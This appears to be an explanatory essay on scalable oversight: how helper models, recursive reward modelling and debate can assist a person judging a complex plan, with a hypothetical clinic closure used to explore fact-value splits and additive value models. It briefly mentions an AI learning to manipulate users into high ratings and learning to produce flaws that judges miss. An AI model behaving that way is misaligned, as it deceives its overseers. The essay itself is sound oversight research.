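# Dividing the evaluation of a complex plan between helper models and human judgement

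## How helper models assist a person who must judge a plan

People responsible for a large decision often have to judge a plan that they could not have written and cannot check line by line. They have long given parts of this job to accountants, engineers and lawyers, while keeping the final verdict for themselves. AI models can now take on some of those parts, and a model that does so is called a helper model. Somebody must first split the evaluation into narrower questions, which is called decomposition. The answer to each question is a sub-judgement, and combining the sub-judgements into a verdict on the whole plan is called recombination.

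A model can look up or calculate the answers to some of these questions. Others depend on what the person cares about, and it is far from obvious that a model can answer those for them. The person therefore has to decide which questions to delegate.

The idea of the helper model comes from research on training AI, where people had to evaluate work that was becoming too hard for them to judge without help. Researchers use the term "scalable oversight" for methods in which AI helps people supervise such work.

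### Why people judge what AI produces

A language model that has only learned to continue text makes a poor assistant. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, one of several ways developers correct this, relies on human judgements. Lambert (2025) describes three steps in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Developers first train a model that can follow a user's questions. They then collect people's preferences between answers and train a second model, the reward model, to predict those preferences. Finally, they adjust the first model so that the reward model scores its answers highly.

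The verdicts are usually comparisons because people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). The reward model gives every answer a score, r. Under a standard assumption, the Bradley-Terry-Luce model, the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^(−d)), where d is r(A) − r(B). If the scores are equal, the probability is 50%. If A's score is higher by 1, it is about 73%, and if higher by 2, about 88%. Training looks for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. Only differences between scores matter, so the scores rank answers against each other, but no particular score means "good enough".

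The AI then learns to score well on the reward model r. Lambert calls the reward signal "at best a proxy", and r copies the judges' preferences imperfectly. Developers therefore usually subtract a penalty from the score when the AI drifts far from its starting point, which limits how far it can exploit mistakes in r. The penalty doesn't correct the judges' own errors. If they keep approving answers with a flaw they cannot see, r learns to reward the flaw and the AI learns to produce it.

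A program can judge some work by running tests on code or comparing a mathematical answer with the known one. Models are now trained on such tasks as well as on preferences. A plan to reorganise a public service has no known correct answer to check it against, so somebody has to judge it.

### Where unaided judgement gives out

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018), written mostly by researchers at the AI company DeepMind, built a research programme around this set-up. A user gives feedback, a reward model learns the user's intentions from it, and an agent (an AI that acts to achieve something) learns to earn reward. The scheme assumes that a model can learn what the user wants accurately enough, and that for many tasks evaluating a result is easier than producing it. The paper illustrates the second assumption with a problem from computer science.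 Finding a round trip through a network that visits every point exactly once can take an enormous amount of time, but checking a proposed trip is quick.

Checking an output is usually easier than producing it, but there are exceptions. One that matters for plans is a bare yes or no, which may be no easier to check than to work out. Leike and colleagues note that the assumption holds again once the user also asks for an explanation, because evaluating an explanation is typically easier than producing one. An adviser's approval of a plan is therefore of little use to the person judging it unless it comes with reasons that person can check.

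Some work is too hard for a person to judge unaided, even when it comes with reasons. It may be extremely technical, like machine code, or highly complex, like a corporate computer network. Its effects may also take a long time to appear, as in Leike and colleagues' example of introducing a new gene into an ecosystem. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, put economic policy in the same class and call such tasks "beyond human scale". A person could judge an economic policy by watching growth for several years, but an AI would learn very slowly from such delayed judgements. A quicker measure, such as how satisfied users say they are, is tempting, but an AI that optimizes hard for it may learn to manipulate users into giving high ratings.

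Length is a separate obstacle. OpenAI's *summarizing books* observes that a judge of book summaries would have to read each book first, which takes many hours. The volume of AI output has since become the more pressing form of this problem. In January 2026 Leike, by then at the AI company Anthropic, wrote in *Alignment is not solved* that people could still read and understand what models produced. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, accept that experts can mostly follow AI output but argue that its volume threatens to overwhelm them long before its difficulty does. Their evidence comes from software, where Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes 75% or more of their new code. The same concern applies to a board with a fortnight to read a 600-page plan, because one reader may understand each page and still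 be unable to take in the whole.

### Recursive reward modelling

Leike and colleagues proposed recursive reward modelling, in which a person still judges the work but has help from models trained earlier on simpler tasks. Each new model is trained on these assisted human evaluations.

The procedure starts with an agent, A1, whose task is narrow enough for the user to judge alone. The user gives feedback on A1's work, a reward model learns from the feedback, and A1 learns to score well on that model. The user then moves to a second agent, A2, whose task is more general and whose results the user could not judge unaided, so A1 helps the user judge them. A new reward model learns from these assisted judgements, and A2 trains against it. A2 can then help the user judge A3, and so on. Leike and colleagues suggest that in practice it might make more sense to train all the agents together, and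 that they could even be copies of one model.

A1 can supply relevant background information, summarise large quantities of data, interpret what is happening inside A2, or solve a sub-problem that the user has separated out. Leike explained the reasoning behind the chain in a talk, *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*: evaluating work should be easier than generating it, help makes evaluation easier still, and the helper's job is easier to evaluate than the work under review.

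The 2018 paper gives two imagined examples. In the first, an agent writes a fantasy novel. To reward it properly, the user would have to read and assess every draft in full. Helpers therefore extract the plotline, check spelling and grammar, summarise how the characters develop and assess the flow of the prose. Each of these jobs concerns one aspect of the book and requires far less text than a novel, and most educated people could do it. In the second example, an agent runs experiments and writes a research paper. Another agent reviews whether the experiments were sound, whether the paper reports them accurately, and whether it is clear, interesting and new. Human peer reviewers routinely do this for papers they could not have written. Leike and colleagues treat all these jobs alike as help with evaluation, though they are very different, ranging from checking spelling to judging whether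 a result is interesting.

In both examples, one agent does the whole task, such as writing an entire novel, and only the evaluation is divided. Other methods divide the task itself. Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), for instance, trained a version of the language model GPT-3 to summarise whole novels by summarising short sections, then summarising those summaries, until one summary covered the book. People could judge the higher-level summaries by reading the lower-level ones instead of the novel. Dividing the task affected the product, because anything the lower-level summaries left out was also missing from the final one. Dividing only the evaluation leaves the product intact, but the verdict can still be wrong, as when a coherent plan gets a bad review because each reviewer saw only a fragment.

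As the chain grows, the user does a smaller share of the evaluating and works at a higher level of abstraction. Leike and colleagues compare this to a company in which each manager evaluates only their direct reports, with help from other teams, and the chief executive takes instructions from the user. For the approach to work, they say, the decomposition has to cover every aspect of the result that matters. They leave open whether small mistakes by early helpers grow into larger ones further up the chain.

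### The plan and its weakness

Leike has also explained the method as a game. One model proposes a plan, and a second model names the largest weakness it can find in it. The human decides whether this is a weakness and how serious it is, and then whether the plan is still acceptable despite it. If the plan is acceptable, the first model wins; otherwise, the second model wins.

Let φ(x,y) stand for "plan x survives weakness y". The first model tries to show that some plan survives every weakness anyone could raise against it, written ∃x∀y φ(x,y). The second model tries to show that any plan the first model proposes has a weakness it does not survive. The 2018 paper uses the same formula for one round of assisted evaluation and contrasts it with ∃x φ(x), which describes ordinary reward modelling, where the agent offers x and the user passes or fails it without help.

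One model searches for possible plans and the other for possible objections, and both can search far more widely than a person could. The symbol φ stands for the human's judgement. The formula does not specify what counts as a weakness or how bad a weakness must be to defeat the plan. Two people can agree on every detail of a plan and an objection and still declare different winners, because their φ differs. Leike and colleagues deliberately set aside the questions of whose preferences should count and how to combine those of several people. They consider one agent with one user, so their φ belongs to a single person.

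A strict pass or fail is a simplification, since a real user could grade the plan on a scale. The game saves human time mainly because the second model must look for the plan's largest weakness rather than just any weakness. If it finds that one reliably, the human can look at it and skip the rest.

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether models can find weaknesses that people miss in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022). They trained language models to write critiques of short summaries, each of which dealt with one aspect of a story or article. Paid reviewers then looked for flaws in such summaries, some with the model's critiques and some without. Reviewers with critiques found about 50% more flaws. When people had written a summary to mislead, reviewers with critiques also found the planted flaw 50% more often. In an earlier trial, reviewers found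 an average of 0.74 flaws working alone, 1.06 with four critiques and 1.31 with eight, and took roughly six minutes in all three conditions.

The reviewers in this experiment could have read the whole passage themselves, so the result is good evidence that helpers catch what people overlook, but weaker evidence about material that people cannot follow at all. Saunders and colleagues also found no clear trend of larger models narrowing the gap between their ability to tell good answers from bad ones and their ability to explain what is wrong with the bad ones. This gap matters for the game because a second model that detects a weakness but fails to describe it lets the plan pass.

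### Two related methods

In iterated amplification, proposed by Christiano and colleagues, a person breaks a hard question into subquestions, copies of the current model answer them, and the person combines the answers. The model then trains to give the combined answer directly, which makes it a better assistant for the next, harder round. The standard for a good answer comes from how the person combines the pieces, not from an outside measure. Christiano and colleagues say this step "usually involves both facts and value judgments", but their experiments did not test it, because they used five toy problems in which a fixed algorithm took the person's place. Leike and colleagues regard recursive reward modelling as a variant of amplification in which the model trains on a learned reward instead of imitating answers.

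*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a method in which two models argue opposite sides in short alternating statements, and a human decides which model gave more true and useful information. One model's gain is the other's loss. The method depends on the claim that refuting a lie is easier than telling one successfully, so that the human can settle a large question by judging a narrow point in dispute. The plan-and-weakness game resembles a short debate, but the human's job differs. In the two-step versions that Saunders and colleagues compare, the human in a debate judges only whether the objection is valid, and the answer is rejected if it is. In recursive reward modelling, the human judges the objection and then uses it to judge the answer, so they can still accept an answer if the objection is valid but minor.

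These oversight protocols are not established practice, and Bodkin and colleagues report no documented case of a leading AI developer using them in production. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute think it is unclear whether the protocols work on fuzzy tasks where human judgement is systematically flawed. A fuzzy task has no clear evaluation criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree on it. Judging a public plan is largely work of this kind. Splitting such a task produces some parts that are just as fuzzy, and Bowkis and colleagues hold that splitting helps only as long as each part is easier to judge correctly than the whole. Leike reports that his team at Anthropic spent a good part of 2025 on hard fuzzy tasks and made little progress, for reasons it did not fully understand.

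### A plan to close two clinics

A hypothetical health authority plans to replace two rural clinics with a mobile unit, which would save 4 million a year. Its 20,000 patients each make six visits a year. Travel for each visit would be 6 minutes shorter for 18,000 of them (90%) and 40 minutes longer for the other 2,000. Over a year, each patient in the larger group would gain 36 minutes, and each patient in the smaller group would lose four hours.

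Let this plan be x. A helper model that searches for its largest weakness might well return the 2,000 patients and their four hours. The director who must decide can quickly check the multiplication, but she still has to judge whether the plan survives this weakness, which is φ. A different helper might return another weakness, such as a treatment that the clinics provide and the mobile unit cannot, and she would then have to judge whether the plan survives that one.

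Long before she reaches a verdict, she faces questions such as these, in no particular order:

- Does the saving of 4 million include the cost of buying, staffing and repairing the mobile unit?
- Where do the travel times come from, and do they hold in winter or for people without a car?
- Is a saving of 6 minutes worth anything to the person who gets it?
- Who are the 2,000 patients, and are they older, poorer or sicker than the rest?
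- How many of them would stop coming?
- Can many small gains make up for a few large losses?
- What would the authority do with the money?
- Which treatments can the mobile unit provide, and what happens on a day when it breaks down?
- Does the authority owe more to people who already live far from care?
- Could it close one clinic and keep the other?
- If the plan goes badly, how hard would it be to reopen the clinics?
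- How sure should the director be before she signs?

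## Questions of fact and questions of value inside one evaluation

Some of the director's questions are about present or future facts, such as whether the 4 million includes the cost of running the mobile unit. Others are about what matters, how much it matters, or what the authority may trade for what, and their answers are value judgements. The simplest proposal is for helper models to answer the questions of fact and for the human to answer the questions of value.

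Much of the rule's appeal is political. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026), which deals with AI in government, argues that trade-offs between values need a democratic mandate that no technical system can supply, however capable. Officials who let an AI system resolve these trade-offs alone risk "values laundering", in which a contestable choice looks like a neutral calculation. The rule guards against this only if people can tell questions of fact from questions of value, and philosophers have doubted for most of a century that they can.

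### Where the rule comes from

The rule assumes that every decision follows from both factual premises and value premises. Herbert Simon put this idea at the centre of *Administrative Behavior* (1947), his study of how organisations decide. As Simonsen summarises the scheme in *Herbert A. Simon* (1994), a value is any statement of what ought to be, however certain, and a fact is any statement of what is, however conjectural. A wild guess about next winter's roads is therefore factual, and "patients should not die for want of a doctor" is a value even though nobody disputes it. What the patients want is also a question of fact, but whether the authority ought to give it to them is a question of value.

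Simon divided a decision into three steps, which were listing the possible strategies, working out the consequences of each, and comparing those sets of consequences. The second step depends on knowledge and the third on values. He preferred this to the more familiar scheme of means and ends, partly because that scheme does not separate facts from values cleanly, since most ends are themselves means to something further. For example, a shorter journey is a transport planner's goal, but for a patient it is only a way of getting treated, and whether shorter journeys get more people treated is a factual question.

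A second premise is that questions of fact and questions of value can stay apart until the end, when simple arithmetic from decision theory combines the answers. Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, illustrates this with a man deciding whether to skate on a frozen lake. He thinks the ice is four times as likely to hold as to break. An afternoon's skating is worth 1 to him and a soaking is worth −1. Weighting these values by the 4-to-1 odds gives (4 × 1) + (1 × −1) = 3 for skating, against 0 for staying on the shore, so he should skate.

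More generally, let p be the probability that the ice holds, G the gain if it does and L the loss if it doesn't. Skating is worth it when pG is greater than (1 − p)L, or equivalently when p is greater than L/(G + L). If gain and loss are equal, the skater needs to be more than 50% sure that the ice will hold. If a soaking is nine times as bad as skating is good, he needs to be more than 90% sure, even though the ice is the same, so a man who is 80% sure should stay on the shore. One person could supply p and another could independently supply G and L.

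The economist Robin Hanson has proposed organising a whole government this way, arguing that separate institutions should supply the values and the factual estimates. *Futarchy* describes a scheme in which citizens vote on values and bet on beliefs. Elected representatives define a measure of national welfare, and speculators bet on how high it will be if a proposed policy passes and how high if it fails. Organisers call off the bets whose condition is not met. If market prices clearly indicate that the policy would raise expected welfare, it becomes law. Hanson said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that democracy combines a system for aggregating values with one for aggregating information, and that he wants to replace only the second.

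If helper models replace the speculators, futarchy becomes the rule for dividing an evaluation. Hanson calls it untried. The representatives would also have more to do than his slogan suggests. He thinks national income may be a good enough measure of welfare but would like to add happiness, inequality, health, leisure and the environment. The representatives would then have to write down, before the betting starts, how much of one makes up for a loss of another. The director would need a similar formula for travel time, money and missed treatment before she saw a forecast.

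### How sure is sure enough

The most influential objection is that answering a factual question with a plain yes requires a value judgment. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, starts from the claim that scientists accept and reject hypotheses as part of their job. Since evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, anyone who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it has to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. People rightly demand more evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxin than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects.

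Rudner's argument was about accepting hypotheses. He thought the familiar arguments that scientists have biases or choose their topics for personal reasons were weak, because a defender of value-free science can reply that biases are lapses and that the choice of topic comes before the science. It is harder to claim that accepting a hypothesis lies outside science. Philosophers now use Carl Hempel's term "inductive risk" for the chance of being wrong when one accepts or rejects a hypothesis.

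Suppose the director asks whether the estimated travel times hold in winter, and a helper model answers yes, as it does whenever it is at least 80% sure. That cut-off is right for someone for whom the loss from a mistaken yes (L) is four times the gain from a correct one (G), since L/(G + L) is then 0.8. The director's ratio may be quite different, and she did not give it in her question, so the answer contains a value judgement that she never made.

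Jeffrey accepted Rudner's reasoning but drew the opposite conclusion. He argued that if accepting a hypothesis takes a value judgement, scientists should instead report probabilities and leave the decision to whoever has to act. His example is a batch of polio vaccine that may contain active virus. A doctor might want it for children and a vet for pet monkeys, and the same probability that the batch is clean could be high enough for the monkeys but too low for the children. A scientist who declares the batch clean, or not clean, will therefore mislead one of them. Always applying the strictest standard does not help, because it gives the wrong answer for every less demanding use. The director can follow Jeffrey's advice immediately by asking her helpers for a probability instead of a yes.

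Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports that the probability is p accepts the hypothesis that it is p, and so must also decide whether the evidence is good enough. Jeffrey answered that scientists should not accept hypotheses about probabilities any more than other hypotheses, but he listed this objection among the most serious difficulties for his own view. He also admitted that his account looks nothing like science as people know it. Electrodynamics textbooks print Maxwell's equations as laws, without a degree of confirmation.

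The philosopher Heather Douglas revived the dispute. In *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*, she repeats Rudner's point that estimates of uncertainty only push the value judgement back a level, and adds that to her knowledge his critics never addressed it. Jeffrey did address it, but only in his final paragraph. Douglas's more original argument is about the choices researchers make long before they have a probability to report.

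Douglas's main case, told most fully in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), is a study of dioxin, a toxic pollutant. Toxicologists at Dow Chemical gave rats dioxin for two years and published counts of their liver tumours in 1978. A pathologist recounted the tumours for the US Environmental Protection Agency in 1980, and seven pathologists did so again in 1990 at the request of the paper industry. The three counts differed, although all used the same slides of liver tissue from female rats. In 1990 the seven pathologists could not agree even with a new classification system meant to make things clearer, so they decided what a slide showed by a majority vote of at least four.

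A pathologist who calls every borderline slide healthy will miss some cancers, and regulators may then allow too much dioxin. Calling them all cancerous will raise some false alarms, and industry may pay for needless regulation. Which mistake is worse depends on how much one cares about public health and industry's costs. Readers of the final report see only the totals, so they can no longer make that choice. Maine relaxed its water standards based on the 1990 recount.

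Douglas thinks values help decide which error to risk, but only where the evidence leaves room for more than one reading. She does not think they count as evidence. Wanting dioxin to be harmless is no reason to see fewer tumours, and she supports hiding from pathologists which rats received which dose. In this study the doses could not be fully hidden, because the two higher ones left other visible damage in the liver.

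AI models also make such choices. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of automated red teaming, in which one model searches for harmful behaviour in another. The searching model must decide which behaviours to look for, how to interpret an ambiguous record and how to present its findings, even though the task looks technical and well defined.

The clinic plan also has borderline cases. Suppose a helper estimates how many patients would stop coming by looking at a district that closed a similar clinic. Of 1,000 patients there, 60 clearly gave up treatment, and another 40 disappeared from the records and may have found a doctor elsewhere. The helper would forecast 120 lost patients among the director's 2,000 if it left out those 40, and 200 if it counted them. Attaching a probability to either forecast would not show whether the helper had counted them.

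The helper could report both figures, which largely answers Douglas's objection when a single choice makes most of the difference. This becomes impractical when there are many choices, since ten choices with two options each give 1,024 possible results, too many to read. Institutions often deal with this by deciding in advance which way to err. Emergency departments, to take Douglas's example, accept many false alarms to avoid missing a heart attack, while courts let some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent. The director could similarly tell her helpers to count doubtful cases as lost patients. That keeps the value judgement with her, but she has to make it before the factual work begins, which the simple form of the rule does not require.

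### Words that describe and judge at once

A helper can get every fact right and still report them in words that pass judgement. Philosophers call "good", "bad", "right" and "wrong" thin concepts because they evaluate something while describing very little of it. Thick concepts such as "cruel", "selfish" and "generous" both describe and evaluate. A selfish act is bad in some way and must involve putting oneself ahead of others. The label comes from Bernard Williams's *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* explains that Williams held that whether a thick concept applies depends on how the world is, and that when it applies, it often gives someone a reason to act. "Safe" works similarly in a public plan. Someone who calls the mobile unit safe reports that the risk is low and judges it low enough to accept.

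The rule could cope with thick concepts if people could separate each one into a description and an attitude towards the thing described. The philosopher Olle Blomberg credits Charles Stevenson and R. M. Hare with versions of this analysis. A helper could then supply the description and the human the attitude. "Safe" separates quite easily into the number of serious incidents per 100,000 visits and the number that the authority is willing to accept.

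"Cruel" is harder to separate into a description and a value judgement. Hilary Putnam argued in *The Collapse of the Fact/Value Dichotomy* (2002) that nobody can state the descriptive part of "cruel" without using the word itself or a synonym. "Causes great suffering" is inadequate, because surgeons before anaesthetics caused great suffering and were not usually being cruel. If Putnam is right, a helper can tell which policies are cruel only by adopting, at least in imagination, the moral outlook from which people use the word.

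Philippa Foot claimed that some evaluations follow directly from facts. In her example, anyone who accepts that a remark causes offence by showing a lack of respect cannot consistently deny that it is rude. If she is right, a helper that establishes the facts will sometimes have established the evaluation as well. The usual reply, modelled on one of Hare's, applies the same reasoning to "lewd", a word that many people reject. An overt sexual display is lewd, and what is lewd is bad in a way, so the display is bad in a way. Yet many people accept that a display is overtly sexual and see nothing bad in it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy doubts that this reply is decisive, since refusing to call the display lewd may be like refusing to call a dried plum a prune, which doesn't stop it from being one.

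In the plan-and-weakness game, many of the words a helper would naturally use in its objections are thick, meaning that they describe and evaluate at once. "The plan abandons 2,000 patients" and "2,000 patients would travel 40 minutes longer for each visit" may rest on the same data, but the first already suggests that the plan fails. The director can ask for the second kind of sentence. On Hare's view she loses nothing, because she can add the attitude herself, but on Putnam's she may lose something, because "abandons" could pick out a pattern in how the authority treats these people that no list of minutes and distances contains. It seems sensible to ask for the plain description first, and then for the loaded word and the helper's reasons for choosing it.

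### Finding out what one wants

Even if people could sort every question correctly as fact or value, they might not know their own values at the start. The American philosopher John Dewey argued in *Theory of Valuation* (1939) that people work out what they want partly by examining what it would take to get it. He borrowed a story by Charles Lamb in which villagers discover roast pork when a house burns down with pigs inside, and then keep burning down houses to get more. Dewey pointed out that this would not be ridiculous if the worth of an end had nothing to do with the means.

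Simon, whose scheme the rule follows, accepted part of this point. According to Simonsen, he saw one limit of human rationality in the fact that consequences lie in the future, so people have to imagine feelings they have not yet had and can anticipate their values only imperfectly.

Suppose the director sets a reasonable goal, that average travel time should not rise. Her helpers report that it would fall by 1.4 minutes a visit, because a gain of 6 minutes for 90% of patients slightly outweighs a loss of 40 minutes for the other 10%. The plan meets her goal, but when she sees how the average was produced, she realises that she never meant to endorse anything like this. The helpers made no mistake, and her goal was not exactly a mistake either, but she had not known that she cared about the longest journeys until she saw a plan that lengthened them.

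This is a reason not to do all the valuing before the fact-finding, though facts and values remain different. The objection is strongest against schemes such as Hanson's, which set the measure of success before the forecasts are made. (His representatives manage the measure as well as define it, so they could presumably revise it between policies.) A director who takes Dewey seriously will state a goal and keep revising it in light of what the helpers find. To do that, she has to see some of their working as well as the result, so delegation saves her less time.

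### How easy the answer is to judge

Research on AI oversight mostly sorts questions differently, by how well people can judge the answers. Bowkis and colleagues place tasks on a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy. A crisp task has clear evaluation criteria, meaning people can verify success and experts reliably agree on the right answer. Examples include proving a mathematical result and writing the code for an experiment. Fuzzy tasks, such as drawing out the implications of a research paper, lack such criteria.

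Some fuzzy tasks are easy. Most people can tell whether a photograph contains a bus, though they would struggle to say precisely what makes the answer correct. Bowkis and colleagues therefore single out the fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically flawed, and call these hard to supervise. People tend to err in the same direction on these tasks, so asking more people helps little. For example, nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted, despite a lack of evidence, that light travels through an invisible medium called the aether. Their agreement did not show that they were right, and they changed their minds only after the experiments of Michelson and Morley and then Einstein's special relativity.

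Questions of fact and questions of value can fall at the same point on this scale. In his talk *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Leike gave three examples of somewhat fuzzy questions: which of two answers is better or less offensive, whether a statement is true, and whether a human came to harm during an AI agent's long series of actions. The first is a question of value, the second is usually a question of fact, and "harm" in the third is arguably a thick concept. For his purposes they posed the same problem, because nobody had a reliable set of correct answers to train on.

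A question of fact can be impossible to settle. If a government drops a policy, for example, nobody can check forecasts about it, because the events that would test them never happen. A question of value can be so easy that nobody bothers to ask it. It isn't fully crisp, because no test verifies the answer, but like the bus in the photograph, it gives people no trouble.

| | Easy to judge | Hard to judge |
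|---|---|---|
| **Fact** | Do the bed numbers for each ward add up to the total that the hospital reports? | Would fewer people have died last year if the city had built its hospital somewhere else? |
| **Value** | Is it worse for a patient to lose a leg than to wait an extra hour? | How much should a health service spend on a few months of life for one patient when the money could treat many milder illnesses? |

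The idea of systematically flawed judgement needs care in the bottom row. Calling a judgement flawed assumes that it can be wrong, and philosophers disagree about whether value judgements have correct answers. Assessing the director's verdicts by her own standards avoids that dispute. If she approves a plan described as a gain for 90% of patients and rejects the same plan described as a loss for 10%, at least one of her verdicts is mistaken by those standards.

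Five questions about the clinic plan show how the two distinctions combine. The first is whether the saving of 4 million includes the cost of buying, staffing and repairing the mobile unit. This is a crisp question of fact, because the budget either has lines for those costs or doesn't, and a helper can point to the page.

How many of the 2,000 patients would stop coming is also a question of fact, but a much harder one. If the authority keeps the clinics open, nobody will ever find out. If it closes them, the records will show who stopped coming, but not who would have stopped anyway. Inductive risk is also greatest for this question, because the forecast depends on how the helper treats doubtful cases.

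Some value questions are easy to answer. Almost everyone would agree that the authority must not leave a patient who needs urgent treatment with nowhere to go on a day when the unit breaks down. The director's time is better spent finding out whether the plan provides a backup, which is a question of fact. People are more likely to disagree about whether many small gains can make up for a few large losses, which is also a value question. Two people can agree on every figure in the plan and still disagree about this, and a better forecast will not resolve their disagreement.

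The fifth question is whether the mobile unit is adequate. The answer depends on a standard that the question does not give, although the question sounds technical and would probably appear among the technical details in an annex to a long plan. One part of the question is clear and factual: which treatments the unit can carry out. Another part is a forecast of how often the unit will be off the road. The rest is about what patients are entitled to expect, which may differ between someone who needs a yearly check-up and someone who needs dialysis three times a week.

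A helper that is given the whole question has to apply some standard to answer it. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) warns that people who treat a model's output as neutral information may unknowingly adopt the values built into it, and cites studies that found consistent political and cultural leanings in widely used models. The director can avoid this by setting the standard herself, for instance that the unit must offer every treatment the clinics gave more than 50 times last year and must run on 95% of scheduled days. The helper then has a factual question to answer, and the director has made the value judgement about whether the unit must offer less common treatments.

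## When judgements of the parts add up to a judgement of the whole

Once the director has an answer to each of her questions, she still has to turn the answers into one verdict. A common method is to score the plan on each thing that matters, multiply each score by a weight and add up the results. Decision analysts call this an additive value model and write it as

v(x) = Σ wᵢvᵢ(xᵢ) = w₁v₁(x₁) + w₂v₂(x₂) + … + wₙvₙ(xₙ).

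Here x is a plan, and x₁ to xₙ are its levels on n attributes, such as the yearly saving and the length of journeys. The function vᵢ scores the level of attribute i from 0 for the worst level under consideration to 1 for the best. The weights wᵢ add up to 1.

The model suits delegation well, because each helper can score one attribute and ignore the rest. But adding the scores is valid only if the director's preferences have a certain structure.

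### When adding is valid

The main condition is mutual preferential independence, which means that the director's preferences within any group of attributes don't depend on the levels at which the others are held fixed. The economist Gérard Debreu proved in 1960 that with three or more attributes, and some technical assumptions such as continuity, an additive model can reproduce a person's ranking if and only if this condition holds. Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa turned the result into a practical method in *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (1976).

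The clinic plan could easily violate the condition. Suppose the attributes are money, journey time and the range of treatments. If the mobile unit offers only yearly check-ups, the director might accept ten extra minutes per journey in return for 500,000 a year. If it also offers dialysis, which patients need three times a week, she might want 2 million a year for the same ten minutes. Her trade-off between time and money then depends on the treatments, and no set of scores and weights will reproduce her ranking.

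With only two attributes, preferential independence is too weak to guarantee an additive model. It requires only that the director prefer shorter journeys whatever the saving, and larger savings whatever the journey time. Keeney and Raiffa therefore use a stronger requirement, the corresponding trade-offs condition. Suppose that when journeys are short and the saving is small, the director would pay 100,000 to cut 5 minutes from a journey. When journeys are short and the saving is large, she would pay 300,000 for the same cut. When journeys are long and the saving is small, she would pay 100,000 to cut 2 minutes. An additive model fits her only if she would pay 300,000 to cut 2 minutes when journeys are long and the saving is large.

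These conditions concern only which plan she prefers. People who build additive models usually also ask, one attribute at a time, how much better one level is than another. Smith and Dyer (2021), in *On (Measurable) Multiattribute Value Functions*, point out that this practice further assumes difference independence, which means that an improvement on one attribute is worth the same whatever the levels of the others. They say that many analysts, once including Smith, make this assumption without noticing. They take it from the theory in Dyer and Sarin's *Measurable Multiattribute Value Functions* (1979).

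Smith and Dyer give an example in which a person values a life by multiplying its quality, the square root of its length and a function of yearly consumption. The trade-off between any two of these does not depend on the third, so preferential independence holds, and adding the logarithms gives the right ranking. But better health is worth more in a long life than in a short one, so difference independence fails. If an analyst asks which quality of life lies halfway between 0.2 and 1, the person will naturally answer 0.6, but the additive model requires about 0.45. An analyst who builds the additive model from the natural answers may rank some lives in the wrong order.

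### The clinic and the ambulance

A smaller example shows how this can mislead someone who relies on helpers. A village has a clinic and an ambulance. To the official responsible, the two together are worth 9, the clinic alone 8, the ambulance alone 7, and neither 0. One helper reports that losing the ambulance would reduce the value by 1 (9 − 8), and another that losing the clinic would reduce it by 2 (9 − 7). Both are correct, but an official who adds their answers will expect losing both to reduce the value by 3, when it would actually fall by 9.

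This violates difference independence but not preferential independence. The official prefers having each service whether or not the other is available, but the ambulance adds 1 when the clinic is open and 7 when it is closed. The helpers' values of 3, 2, 1 and 0 still put the four possibilities in the right order.

The error matters once the official compares the loss with something else. Suppose that closing both services would free money worth 5. The helpers' total of 3 makes this look like a good bargain, but the real loss is 9. (If the money is worth the same whatever happens to the services, the example with three attributes breaks preferential independence too, because the amount of money that makes up for losing the ambulance depends on whether the clinic is open.)

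The official can repair the model by adding a term for the combination. Let c be 1 if the clinic stays and 0 if it goes, and define a the same way for the ambulance. The value is then 8c + 7a − 6ca, where the last term subtracts the benefit that the two services duplicate. The official can also treat "clinic and ambulance" as one attribute with four levels and give it to one helper. Smith and Dyer likewise suggest redefining the attributes until difference independence holds.

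The director's plan has the same weakness, since it closes two clinics. If a separate helper studies each closure, assuming that the other clinic stays open, both may report a modest loss. She could ask a helper which services can replace one another, which is mostly a factual question, and then judge those services together. Ten services make 45 pairs, so she would want the helper to pick out the few that matter.

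### Where the weights come from

In an additive model, an attribute's weight measures how much it is worth to go from the worst level of that attribute to the best, compared with doing the same on the other attributes. The weight therefore depends on how far apart those levels are.

Suppose the director is comparing plans that save between 0 and 4 million a year and add between 0 and 40 minutes to the journeys of the 2,000 patients. She would give up 1 million to spare these patients 10 minutes a visit, and the same rate applies across the whole range. The full 40 minutes are then worth 4 million, as much as the largest saving, so savings and travel time each get a weight of 0.5.

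Her staff draw up a new shortlist on which no plan adds more than 10 minutes, though the savings still run from 0 to 4 million. She now values the whole range of journey times at only 1 million, so the correct weights are 0.2 for journeys and 0.8 for savings. A plan that adds 10 minutes and saves 2 million scores (0.2 × 0) + (0.8 × 0.5) = 0.4. Leaving the clinics alone scores (0.2 × 1) + (0.8 × 0) = 0.2. The plan correctly wins, because she values 2 million more than 10 minutes. If a helper keeps the old weights, the plan scores 0.25 and leaving the clinics alone scores 0.5, so leaving them alone wins even though neither the facts nor her values have changed.

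A helper therefore can't use an instruction such as "journeys matter as much as money" unless it is also given the ranges. The rate of 1 million for 10 minutes is a value judgement, because no study of roads or budgets could determine it. Giving every attribute the same weight is also a value judgement, because equal weights set a rate of exchange too.

Equal weights may not give every criterion the same influence. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) shows that an AI judge scoring work against several criteria can separate good work from bad more widely on some criteria than on others. If meeting one criterion raises its score from 0.1 to 0.9 and meeting another raises its score from 0.4 to 0.6, the first counts four times as much under equal weights.

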